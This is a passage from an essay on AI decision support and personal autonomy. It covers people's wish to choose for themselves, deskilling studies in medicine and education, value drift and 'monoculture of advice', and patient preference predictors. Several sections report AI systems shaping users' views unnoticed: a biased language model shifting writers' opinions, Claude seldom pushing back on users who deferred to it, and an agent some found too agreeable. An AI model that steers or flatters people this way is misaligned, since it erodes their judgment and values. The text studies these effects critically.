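Some people may care more about being heard than about deciding. DeCaro and colleagues describe a study by Tyler in which retirees chose between two imaginary investment plans. One promised average returns and a chance to discuss their needs and worries with an adviser, and the other promised above-average returns without the discussion. The first plan was preferred by 62% of them. They gave up no real money, but their answers fit the idea of procedural utility.

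People can also want the right to make a decision and dread using it. Suppose doctors ask a mother whether to stop her newborn's life support. She might wish she didn't have to say yes, and still be outraged if they stopped it without asking her. An experiment that only let her choose between deciding and not deciding wouldn't detect this. She might want the doctors to recommend what they think best and act on it unless she objects, which would reduce the burden of choosing but still let her refuse.

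### From wanting control to its value

The experiments give good evidence that many people care who makes a decision, even when it doesn't affect what they earn. The theory that people want only good results is therefore wrong. It could still be true that only good results benefit them, because people can want things that do them no good.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that people may have come to find choosing rewarding in itself because what they choose for themselves usually suits them better than what others choose for them. People also learn more from a reward if they know what they did to get it. On this account, people choose for themselves as a rule of thumb, even where it doesn't help, as when they pay to pick between meaningless shapes. If Lena's wish to choose her own job came from this rule of thumb, she would feel it just as strongly whether or not choosing had any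 value beyond its results, so her feeling would be poor evidence of such value.

That doesn't show that choosing has no such value. Evolution presumably also explains why parents love their children, and few people would conclude that the love is worthless. The evolutionary explanation of why people want to choose only means that an argument for the value of choosing can't rest on that desire alone.

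The experiments also tested choices that have almost none of the value philosophers have defended. Picking one shape over another shows nothing about the person choosing, so people in London weren't paying for the demonstrative value that Scanlon saw in choosing his wife's present. The size of the premium for choosing shapes therefore can't confirm or refute Scanlon's view. A better test would be to ask people what they would give up to choose a gift for someone they love, or to write a wedding speech themselves, when they know that a machine would do it better.

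For similar reasons, Lena can't use the premiums to decide whether to give up 0.6 points of life satisfaction. That is about 8% of 7.6, more than the average person paid in the lottery experiment but less than the 14% paid by those who liked to choose. These percentages aren't comparable, because life satisfaction, unlike money, is measured on a scale with an arbitrary starting point. If the survey scale ran from 1 to 11 instead of 0 to 10, the same gap would be about 7%. And someone who pays a few pence to choose a lottery might pay far more, or nothing, to choose a career.

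The same caution applies when people are unwilling to choose. If the Deferential Wife paid to have her husband decide, that wouldn't show that deciding has no value for her, because the marriage may have taught her not to want it. But we can't assume that everyone who would rather not choose has been shaped in this way. Many of the people who paid to avoid choosing a lottery may simply have found choosing tedious.

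Preferences matter more directly in deciding how to treat a particular person. If Lena wants to choose her job, that is a reason for the system to let her, even if her wish began as a rule of thumb. If another client would rather not choose and understands what she is handing over, the service shouldn't make her choose just because most people like to.

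## How does relying on advice change the person who relies on it?

If Lena keeps using the system after she starts her new job, it may advise her for years on pay, training and when to change jobs. That advice may then affect how well she could make such decisions alone and what she wants from them.

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue in *Autonomy by Design* that decision support can erode two abilities within a field. *Skilled competence* is the ability to make informed judgments, and *authentic value-formation* is the ability to form values and preferences that are genuinely one's own. Someone can lose either ability in one part of life and keep it in the rest.

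### Knowing when the advice is wrong

People who use a tool skilfully can usually tell when it is failing. A broken shovel looks and feels wrong. A radiologist who sees a patient stop holding their breath during an MRI scan pauses it because she knows the image would be inaccurate. Buijsman and colleagues point out that AI systems rarely show such signs of failure. A wrong answer looks much like a right one, and confidence scores are unreliable because a tiny change to the input can make a system produce a wildly wrong output with high confidence.

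The user then can't tell when to rely on the system and when to check. This makes her less competent even if she has forgotten nothing, since being good at a task includes sensing when one is getting it wrong. Lena had this problem with her savings plans, where overriding the system helped only if she could tell when she knew better.

Doctors seem to trust AI both too much and too little. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a trial in which a model's bad advice misled physicians who had training in AI. In another trial, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model scored 92% by itself. Either the physicians didn't ask it the right questions or they set aside good answers. GPT-4 is an old model now, but a more accurate one wouldn't necessarily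 help doctors who can't tell which answers to accept.

### Losing practice

Skills also fade without use. Buijsman and colleagues cite financial professionals who reported knowing less about their customers, and about how to do their work unaided, as they relied more on AI. Auditors who had mostly worked with support software did worse at audit tasks than others with similar experience, and doctors lost confidence in their own diagnoses. Students who reviewed one another's work gave concrete, relevant suggestions when an AI tool prompted them, but their comments became shorter and more generic without it.

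The students' results are weak evidence that the help harmed them, because they show only that the students did worse without help than they had done with it. That could happen even if their own ability hadn't changed. To show harm, a study would have to compare them with students who never had the help.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) compared people who had used an AI assistant with people who had worked alone, in three experiments with 1,222 participants. In one, 667 people first tried three easy fraction problems unaided. About half then worked through eleven more with help from GPT-5, which already had the answers and appeared in a sidebar, while the rest worked alone. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Those who had used it solved 71% of them,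 and the others solved 77%. The assistant's users also skipped slightly more problems, 10% against 7%, but that difference could be due to chance. An earlier experiment found larger gaps, though the way the researchers excluded weak participants may have exaggerated them.

The kind of help people ask for seems to matter. The 61% of assisted participants who said they mainly asked the assistant for answers later solved 65% of the problems when working without it. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about as many as people who had never had the assistant. Participants chose how to use it, so those who asked for answers may have cared less, although all the groups had done about equally well on the opening problems. Participants' pay also didn't depend on getting the fractions right.

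*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students had more reason to learn. About 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics either with unrestricted access to GPT-4 or without it. Those with access did 48% better than the others in practice, but 17% worse in a later exam without help.

The best-known evidence that experts can lose a skill they already have comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection system in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 patients they examined in the three months before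 the system arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it in the three months afterwards.

That is six fewer patients in every hundred, which would be alarming if AI caused it. But the total number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that this extra work might explain the drop. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study didn't report how long they took to withdraw the instrument, which is when they inspect the bowel.

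A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It measured how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

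| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In Norway, the only statistically significant change was the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and may have grown used to its help, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The trial could have missed a loss among the inexperienced doctors because they were also learning, and by the last phase they were on average 17 months further into the study. Learning is less likely to have hidden a loss among the experienced doctors, whose results barely changed.

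Sánchez calls the Polish finding a "signal", meaning a reason to investigate rather than a demonstrated effect. That seems right, and the Norwegian results are another reason for caution.

### Unnoticed changes in values

Lena would probably notice if she could no longer write a job application. She might not notice that she had started to care more about pay and less about free evenings. Buijsman and colleagues propose that, for a change in values to be a person's own, she must at least be able to become aware of it, since otherwise she can't ask whether it fits who she is. (Christman's test of how a desire came about also depends on this.)

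Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had people write about whether social media is good for society with help from a language model biased towards one side. The writers' posts leaned towards the model's view, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched what they already thought, and 30% when it didn't. Vicente and Matute (2023) gave people biased AI help in classifying medical images. After losing the help, the participants still made more errors than others.

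These experiments measured opinions and errors shortly after a single session. An opinion about social media isn't a value that a person organises her life around, and people who write in favour of a view often move towards it anyway. Buijsman and colleagues think small shifts could accumulate over years into a change of values, but nobody has yet followed users long enough to find out.

If they are right, lost values would be harder to recover than lost skills. A doctor can practise without the machine and measure her detection rate, but Lena would have to use her present values to judge whether they had changed for the worse. The change may also benefit commercial systems. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), whom Buijsman and colleagues cite, found that recommender systems readily promote polarising political content early on, which makes users more likely to accept later recommendations.

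### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

Records of real use give some idea of how often people hand over judgments about their own lives. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. They and their colleagues define a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, or her value judgments or actions don't fit her values. Anthropic's summary gives an example close to Lena's case, in which someone deciding whether to quit a job starts to put titles or pay ahead of the creative fulfilment she really values.

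A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured *potential*, or whether a conversation was of a kind that could disempower someone. A Claude model rated each one from "none" to "severe". For value judgments, a severe case would be a user who systematically leaves moral questions to Claude and trusts only its guidance. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user saying she regretted following the advice. The ratings in the table come from a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to mark with a thumbs up or down.

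| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened | Ratings where potential was moderate or severe | Ratings where it seemed to have happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | None found | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 | Above average | Below average |

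Severe cases were rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software. Users asked what to do or whether they were in the wrong, and mostly accepted the answer. Claude usually didn't push them. Some sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

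These figures are rough. The model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so "moderate" and "severe" count as agreement. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they missed anyone who regretted the advice a month later. But someone who regrets sending a message may regret only that it didn't work.

The high ratings are also ambiguous. A user who asked for help with a difficult message may have liked the answer because it was good, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may have a robust desire to defer. But approval at the time is a poor test of harm, since people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated those conversations above average.

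Finding no distorted value judgments in the main sample is weak evidence that there were none. The method depends on users recognising the problem and telling Claude about it in the same conversation, so it would miss a user whose values had changed without her noticing.

### Preferences that fit the options

People often stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes out of reach are sour. Philosophers call the result an *adaptive preference*. Rubel and colleagues describe a worker who loses interest in promotion, and another whose boss keeps asking for unpaid overtime. The second worker fears losing the job, sees few alternatives, and may come to embrace the extra work because that makes it easier to bear.

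A recommender could have a similar effect without threatening anyone. Suppose Lena's system shows her only jobs she is likely to get and accept. It leaves out small charities because they rarely hire people like her. She gets used to choosing among large firms and gradually stops thinking about charities. The system records that she always picks large firms and shows her more of them. This can happen even though she chooses sincerely and the system gives her only accurate information.

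Adapting to real limits can be sensible. A dancer with a ruined knee who comes to love teaching has no reason to distrust her new preference. Lena's options, however, were limited only by what the system showed her. The charities still exist, and some of them might have hired her.

How satisfied Lena says she is years later can't show whether the advice harmed her. Suppose one job scores 9 for free time and 4 for pay, and another scores 4 for free time and 9 for pay. At first she gives free time 70% of the weight and pay 30%, so the first job is worth 7.5 to her and the second 5.5. After years of advice from a system that emphasises pay, she reverses the weights. She now has the second job and rates it 7.5, the same rating she would have given the first job if she had taken it and kept her old values.

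We can't conclude from her 7.5 that the system harmed her, either, because she might have learned from experience that money matters more than she had thought. The question here is whether she still governs her life by her own values, which is separate from her welfare. A hedonist may be right that she has lost no welfare if she feels equally good in both cases.

Researchers could get better evidence by asking Lena what she cares about before she starts using the system, asking again later, and then showing her both answers along with what the system had emphasised. Her dismay would be a reason to think the change wasn't her own. Her approval would be weaker evidence, because she would be judging by her new values. Researchers could also randomly assign people to advisers with different leanings. If the groups' values then diverged, the advice would be the likely cause, though this wouldn't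 show which changes were bad.

### When many people have the same adviser

An influence that hardly matters to one person can greatly change a population if everyone is exposed to it. Suppose half the people in a town of 1,000 put family first and half put their careers first, and that advice changes the priorities of one person in five, wherever it comes from. If the town has many advisers who lean in different directions, the changes roughly cancel out and the split stays near 500 to 500. If everyone consults one model whose advice favours careers, 100 people switch from family to career and the split becomes 400 to 600.

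When many people rely on the same advice, their values change as well as their choices, so the effect goes further than that of a system that breaks ties the same way for everyone. *The social consequences of AI delegation* calls the possible result a monoculture of advice. The term builds on Kleinberg and Raghavan's (2021) work on *algorithmic monoculture*, which showed that an algorithm can make each decision-maker more accurate and still leave society worse off if everyone relies on it. A population that thinks alike is also worse at noticing its own mistakes.

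Controlled studies have found a similar pattern in creative work, where generative AI can make a person's writing better or more original but also make different people's writing more alike. It is not yet known whether values converge in the same way. That would depend on how many companies supply the models, how similar the models' answers are, how far they adapt to each user and how often people act on the advice. Buijsman and colleagues worry most about users outside the West, since ChatGPT's answers tend to fit American norms and values. But AI could also make people more diverse, for instance by showing a teenager in a small town ways of living that nobody around her has tried.

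The drift might also reinforce itself. Companies train new models partly on what people write, and people increasingly write and decide with help from older models. Removing machine-written text from the training data wouldn't fully solve this, because a letter that someone writes by herself may still express priorities she picked up from a chatbot.

### Compared with what?

Some skills are worth losing. Few people can navigate by the stars now that they have GPS, and Sharma and colleagues don't count this as disempowerment, because drivers can still see the world accurately and go where they want. Buijsman and colleagues accept that a programmer may reasonably lose some ability to write code unaided if she produces better code with an assistant. A loss is more serious if the person needs the skill to catch the machine's mistakes or to manage when the machine is unavailable, as the colonoscopy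 doctors did on days when the system was off.

Human advisers also change people's values, often without anyone noticing, and parents do so throughout childhood. *The social consequences of AI delegation* argues that people can contest a doctor's or lawyer's advice and hold the adviser to account, which is harder with a language model. That difference is real, but most of the people who influence someone's values, such as friends, can't be held to account as a doctor or lawyer can.

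Good support can also build competence. Liu and colleagues note that in Bastani and colleagues' experiment, a version of GPT-4 designed as a tutor avoided part of the harm to students' later results. Even where support teaches the user nothing, other people may benefit from it. Sánchez reports a Swedish breast screening trial with over 100,000 women, in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the work of reading scans by 44%. Many patients would accept some decline in radiologists' unaided skills in exchange for these benefits, as long as the AI kept working.

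How good or bad AI support looks depends on the comparison. In Poland, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with AI and 22.4% without it over the same months, which makes the system look useful, but they had found them in 28.4% before AI was introduced. A fair test would compare these doctors over the same period with similar doctors who never used AI, so that changes in workload or experience affected both groups. It would also measure the AI users' performance with and without the system, since a hospital needs to know how they will do when it works and when it fails.

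Everyone gets their values partly from other people, so there is no uninfluenced group to compare with when judging how advice changes a person's values. The fairest comparison is with the advice the person would otherwise have had. Ten years with the system might leave Lena's values more her own than if she had asked only her father, who thinks everyone should work for the government, but less her own than if she had asked five friends who disagree with one another.

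## Does an accurate prediction of a patient's choice respect the patient?

So far, Lena could have made every decision herself, including those she left to the system. Suppose that years later a stroke leaves her unconscious, and her doctors must decide whether to attempt resuscitation if her heart stops. People usually get what they would choose by choosing it themselves. Lena can no longer choose, but her doctors may still be able to give her the treatment she would have chosen.

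When key medical decisions have to be made, about a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to make them, according to Funer and Hempeler (2026) in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*.

### How other people decide for a patient

Doctors and relatives usually apply three standards in order. They first look for wishes the patient has expressed, ideally in an *advance directive*, a document of instructions she gave while competent. If there isn't one, relatives use *substituted judgment*, which means trying to decide as she would have in her present circumstances. If nobody knows enough about her values to do that, they choose whatever is in her *best interests*.

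Most people never write an advance directive, and those who do can't foresee every situation, so treatment decisions often rely on substituted judgment, which isn't very accurate. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) summarise their 2006 review of 16 studies in which patients said which treatments they would want in imaginary situations, and their relatives or other surrogates separately guessed the answers. Across 2,595 pairs of people and 19,526 pairs of answers, the guesses were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't seem to help. A newer review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median accuracy of 71%. One study it covers did find that surrogates guessed better after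 such discussions.

These percentages can overstate how well relatives know a patient's wishes. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates guessed correctly 96% of the time whether a patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. But 97.5% of the patients wanted it, so a stranger who always answered yes would have done slightly better. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) also found in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* that partners tend to assume the other person would decide much as they would. If Jonas has to guess what Lena would want, his answer may partly reflect what he would want.

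### Two kinds of predictor

Shalowitz and colleagues tested whether a crude rule could predict patients' choices as well as their surrogates could. The rule was that a patient wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and otherwise doesn't want it. It was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4% of the same cases, which were easier than average.

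Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into a *patient preference predictor*. They proposed surveying a large number of people about their circumstances, their values and the treatments they would want in various situations. A program would then use the answers of people similar to an unconscious patient to estimate what she would want. Funer and Hempeler list three roles that Rid and Wendler envisaged for the prediction. It could inform the discussion between doctors and relatives. It could also be a *weak default*, which doctors follow unless a relative objects, or a *strong default*, which they follow unless there is a compelling reason to think it contradicts the patient's values.

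In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed training a language model on a patient's own emails, blog posts, medical records and any questionnaires she had filled in. They describe S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. Data on other people might suggest that most young women of her background would refuse it, while a model trained on her own writing might predict that she would accept it.

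### How accurate are they?

In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third added more about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, but even the best model, at 70.6% accuracy, was wrong about nearly three people in ten.

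Language models have done about as well in a more artificial test. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues generated 50 synthetic patients from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Given 28 of each patient's choices between two treatments, GPT-4 predicted another 20 with 70.5% accuracy. With only five examples, its accuracy was 53%, barely better than chance.

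Nobody has yet shown how well a model trained on a patient's own writing would predict that patient's choices. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), the researchers proposing such a model say they are still working on a prototype. They are encouraged by a study in which researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built a simulation of every one. The simulations matched people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. This is a relative figure, so if people repeat 80% of their own answers, the simulations match only 68% of them. It therefore isn't comparable to the 85% accuracy on medical questions that Earp and colleagues suggest would be much better than most relatives achieve.

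People change their minds, which also limits what any predictor can do. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites research finding that about 30% of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably. Even a perfect record of what Lena wanted last year might not match what she would want now.

### Are facts about other people enough?

Some critics hold that a decision made for a patient should rest only on reasons and evidence that she considered or would have considered. For example, a patient might refuse tube feeding because she dreads dependence, but she would be unlikely to refuse it because most women her age do.

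Suppose that 100 unconscious patients look identical to a population-based predictor, and that 80 of them would refuse resuscitation and 20 would want it. The predictor is right 80 times because it predicts refusal for all of them. Suppose also that their spouses are right 68% of the time about each group. The predictor is more accurate overall, but following it would let all 20 patients who wanted resuscitation die, whereas the spouses would request it for about 14 of them. So accuracy alone doesn't settle whether to replace the spouse, especially if letting someone die against her wishes is worse than reviving someone against hers.

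Predictions based on group data can also perpetuate injustice. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, and *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) attributes this partly to historical mistrust and partly to cultural differences. A predictor could learn this pattern without distinguishing a patient who values every extra day from one who fears that doctors will give up on her too soon.

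The demand that a decision be based on the patient's own reasons is harder to defend as a general rule, because relatives often don't meet it either. Earp and colleagues imagine a grandfather who doesn't want treatment if he is in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery. His family would respect him by following that wish even if they didn't know why he held it. If Jonas assumes that Lena wants what he wants, his guess may have less to do with her reasons than a good statistical model's prediction.

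Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that a personalised predictor does not answer the critics by drawing on the patient's own words. If Lena once wrote to her sister that she never wanted to live on machines, her family could read the message themselves, see when she wrote it and judge whether she was joking. Training a model on the message loses that context. If she wrote nothing relevant, the model relies on patterns from other people while sounding like her, which is worse than a predictor that openly uses statistics. Marchegiani would instead have AI search the patient's records and show the family her relevant statements word for word.

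Earp and colleagues suggest that a model's output could include reasons for its prediction, such as an email in which the patient reacted to a friend's father having a stroke, and people could then assess them. That helps only if the email exists and influenced the prediction. Marchegiani's dilemma, however, leaves out cases where the evidence is spread across many remarks. Lena may never have mentioned resuscitation, while hundreds of small remarks about her grandmother's care home, her own illnesses and her fear of being a nuisance suggest the same choice. No single remark would settle the matter, but a model might still learn something about Lena herself from all of them. Her family couldn't easily check whether it had. A sensible compromise would be to show them the messages first and treat the model's prediction as weaker evidence.

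### A prediction is not a decision

If a man dies without a will, the law may pass his house to his children. That may be exactly what he wanted, but he didn't leave it to them. Similarly, the most important objection to preference predictors is that a patient hasn't made a choice just because someone predicted it correctly. A critic argues in *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* (BMJ, 2024) that respecting autonomy takes more than delivering the "right" treatment. Funer and Hempeler draw on Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who held that an advance directive is more than evidence of what someone would choose, because writing it is itself a choice.

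Suppose Lena wrote a directive refusing resuscitation, but an excellent predictor trained on everything she has written since indicates that she would now want it. If respecting her meant only matching her preferences, her doctors should follow the predictor whenever it was more likely than the directive to be right. On Buchanan and Brock's view, they should normally follow the directive, because she settled the question herself and predicting that she would change her mind is not the same as her changing it. This seems right if she reviewed the directive last year, but it is much less clear if she signed it twenty years ago, before she had children, and forgot about it.

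The objection is a good reason to prefer directives to predictors, but not to prefer spouses to predictors. If Lena left no directive, Jonas's guess is no more her decision than a program's is. This supports the defenders' reply that, since she can't choose now, treating her as she would have wanted is the closest anyone can come to respecting her choice. Earp and colleagues agree that autonomy involves more than satisfying preferences, but they think respect comes in degrees. The critic in BMJ would also allow such tools, but on the different grounds that they could honour the patient's identity and make the decision easier for her relatives.

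But the defenders don't want to match every choice a patient would make. If she would have refused a drip because of a morbid fear of needles, they would still give it to her because it fits her deeper values. That is humane, but doctors would have had to accept the same refusal while she was competent. Once a tool is meant to predict what fits her values rather than what she would say, somebody has to decide which of her likely refusals to discount. Tests like the Swiss one compare predictions with what people say they want, so they don't measure how well a tool predicts what fits their values.

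### What is left for the family?

Relatives have usually decided for a patient because they are close to her and know her best, and these reasons seemed to support each other. If a machine can predict her preferences better than her husband can, only his closeness to her remains as a reason for him to decide. Some people think families have their own claim to make such decisions, though the law in many places does not recognize it. Others think families should decide because patients want them to. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still put family involvement first after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want. An accurate prediction made without the family would leave out something those patients care about.

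*Towards a shared and supported decision-making model* describes Mrs Mia, a 75-year-old with advanced cancer whose wishes about treatment are hard to separate from her relationship with her son. She is a composite of several real patients. Her son comes from abroad, sleeps in her room, and feeds and massages her. Because morphine makes her drowsy and confused, he asks a doctor to stop her regular dose. The doctor agrees to give it only as needed, which leaves her alert but in pain. She never contradicts her son, but sometimes, when a nurse gives her a dose, the two women smile at each other and agree not to tell him.

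A predictor might well estimate more accurately than a patient's son how much morphine she would want for herself. But she may also have wanted him to feel that he was looking after her, and have accepted some pain for that. Her wishes about treatment would then depend partly on her son, as we would expect from accounts of relational autonomy. A good predictor would have to take account of her wishes about him too, but it still couldn't sit with her or give her the chance to be generous to him.

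Some relatives don't think their task is to predict the patient's choice. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers interviewed 26 people who had made decisions for a patient, and 21 supported the idea of a predictor. The other five wouldn't use one because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests. A common view was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. Some also feared that hospitals might use predictions to deny expensive care. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates paid more attention to the patient's well-being than to her preferences. If Jonas reasons this way, a more accurate prediction may not change his decision.

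That depends on what he is claiming. As her husband, he has good reason to expect the doctors to talk to him and let him question the prediction, and he may know about a conversation that left no digital trace. But being her husband doesn't seem to entitle him to have her treated in a way he knows she wouldn't have wanted. The prediction could ease the guilt and doubt that many relatives feel long afterwards, or make them worse if he goes against it. Earp and colleagues would let families decline to see the prediction unless the patient wanted it used. Families who declined wouldn't have to dispute a machine's prediction, though Jonas might later wonder why he had refused to look.

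### Permission in advance

The defenders' best answer to several of these objections is to ask Lena while she can still reply. She could choose Jonas, the predictor or both, say which of her messages a model may use, and decide which prevails if Jonas and the predictor conflict. Using the predictor would then carry out her own decision. Asking her would also meet the objection that people care *how* others work out what they want, and may not want anyone to infer it from their social media posts. Her permission would have to meet the usual conditions for delegating a decision. Because she couldn't revoke it once unconscious, it would be especially important that she understood it beforehand.

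A patient who is going to fill in forms could write an advance directive instead, which Heidi Mertes describes as a simpler tool that would do the job more efficiently. Earp and colleagues reply that campaigns for directives have had little success for decades, and they cite a research summary that found no evidence that advance planning influences end-of-life decisions. But people who never get round to writing a directive may never authorise a predictor either. Defenders of the predictor would then have to rely on a relative's consent or go ahead without any, and they could no longer argue that the patient had given permission.

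Another proposal is for a model to draft a directive that Lena then corrects and signs. This would turn the prediction into her choice, provided she considered the draft before signing. A small study suggests how such an exchange between patient and model might go.

### Training an agent to speak for you

Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, invited 15 people in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, to train a GPT-4o-based agent that might one day speak for them. In four workshops, participants first told the agent what they enjoyed in daily life, what they wanted from medical care, and how much pain and expense they would accept to live longer. They then worked through five situations, from a treatable infection to having only weeks to live while relatives argued. Before seeing the agent's recommendation and reasons in each situation, they decided whether they would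 want resuscitation. They then said whether they agreed with the recommendation and could correct the agent for the next round.

The agent's prediction matched the participant's original choice in 56 of 75 cases, or 75%. Giving the most popular answer to each situation would have matched 53. Participants agreed with the agent in 65 cases, or 86.7%, but that figure includes nine cases in which they had first chosen the opposite and changed their minds after reading the agent's reasons, so it doesn't measure how accurately the agent predicted their choices.

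The nine changes of mind could mean that the agent helped people see what they wanted, or that it talked them into something. One woman said it gave her words for what she was feeling. Another participant complained that it was too agreeable and should have challenged him more. These people could still reject the agent's reasoning, so an agent that is persuasive in a workshop may be no better at speaking for an unconscious patient in hospital, who can't.

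Participants imagined four roles for the agent. It could ask questions that help a person work out her wishes, or let her rehearse difficult situations. With more power, it could defend her wishes as a legal proxy when relatives disagree, or act as a proxy whose decisions need a human's approval. Some participants were keen on the two stronger roles. A man recalled that his mother had wanted a quiet death, but that in the panic of her last hours he told the doctor the wrong thing. A woman said she would trust the agent over a doctor, who she believed was legally required to attempt resuscitation, and sometimes over relatives who want a patient to live no matter what.

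Others set limits. One man thought a decision about life support was too painful for a bot to make, although he had agreed with the agent in four of the five situations. One woman trusted the agent because she had trained it, but she wanted another person to witness the process, which felt "so cold" without one. A widow wanted resuscitation in most of the situations, even though she knew it rarely works, so that her children would know they had tried. An agent that considered only her own chances and comfort would have predicted her choices incorrectly.

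The study used 15 volunteers and imaginary emergencies, so it can't show how many people would really give an agent such power. But six of the volunteers couldn't name anyone they trusted to decide for them. For these six, the alternative to an agent might be a doctor or public guardian who has never met them, rather than a spouse who knows them fairly well.

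## How should a system divide a decision with its user?

Unlike an unconscious patient, who can't take part in the decision about her treatment, Lena can make part of her decision herself and hand over the rest. A system could search for jobs, for instance, and leave her to pick one.

### The parts of a decision

A decision has roughly six parts. The table shows how Lena might divide them with a system when she chooses a job and when she books a flight to a conference.

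| Part | Main reason to keep it | Choosing a job | Booking a flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the aim | Autonomy | Lena says what she wants from work | Lena gives the city and the dates |
| Finding options | Usually weak | The system searches, and Lena asks what it left out | The system searches |
| Weighing them | Autonomy and agency | Lena weighs them, using the system's forecasts | The system picks the cheapest flight at a decent hour |
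| Committing | All three values | Lena accepts the job | The system pays, up to a limit |
| Carrying out | Agency | The system fills in forms, and Lena does the job | The system checks her in |
| Reviewing | Autonomy | Lena asks herself after six months whether the job suits her | Lena glances at the confirmation |

Autonomy gives Lena most reason to set the aim and review the decision herself. If she tells the system that she wants free evenings and work that helps deaf children, it can do a lot of the rest and the result will still reflect what she cares about. But she has to notice for herself if, six months later, she cares less about free evenings than she thought.

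Agency matters more in the middle of the process. Typing her address into an application form isn't part of anything Lena wants to achieve, but negotiating her salary might be.

Relationality can give Lena a reason to keep any part of the decision that affects someone else. If the job is in another city, Jonas should help set the goal and have a chance to say no before she commits. She should probably also tell her current boss herself that she is leaving, though a system could write a more graceful letter.

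These divisions aren't clean, because even the search can gradually change what Lena wants if it never turns up small charities.

Engineers often define the division by the user's role. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme by Feng and colleagues (2025) in which the user of the least autonomous kind of agent is an "operator", who does the long-term planning and calls on the agent for support. Feng and colleagues separate an agent's autonomy (how far it acts without the user) from its capability (how well it performs on tests), so a very capable agent can still leave the commitment to Lena. But a single level of autonomy for a whole task is too coarse for her, because she may want to weigh the options herself and have the agent handle the forms without showing them to her.

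### A rule for delegating

A simple rule for each part is to delegate it if

expected gain in results + effort saved > value lost in the process + expected cost of eroded ability

The value lost in the process is whatever Lena loses by not doing that part herself, whether or not it counts as welfare.

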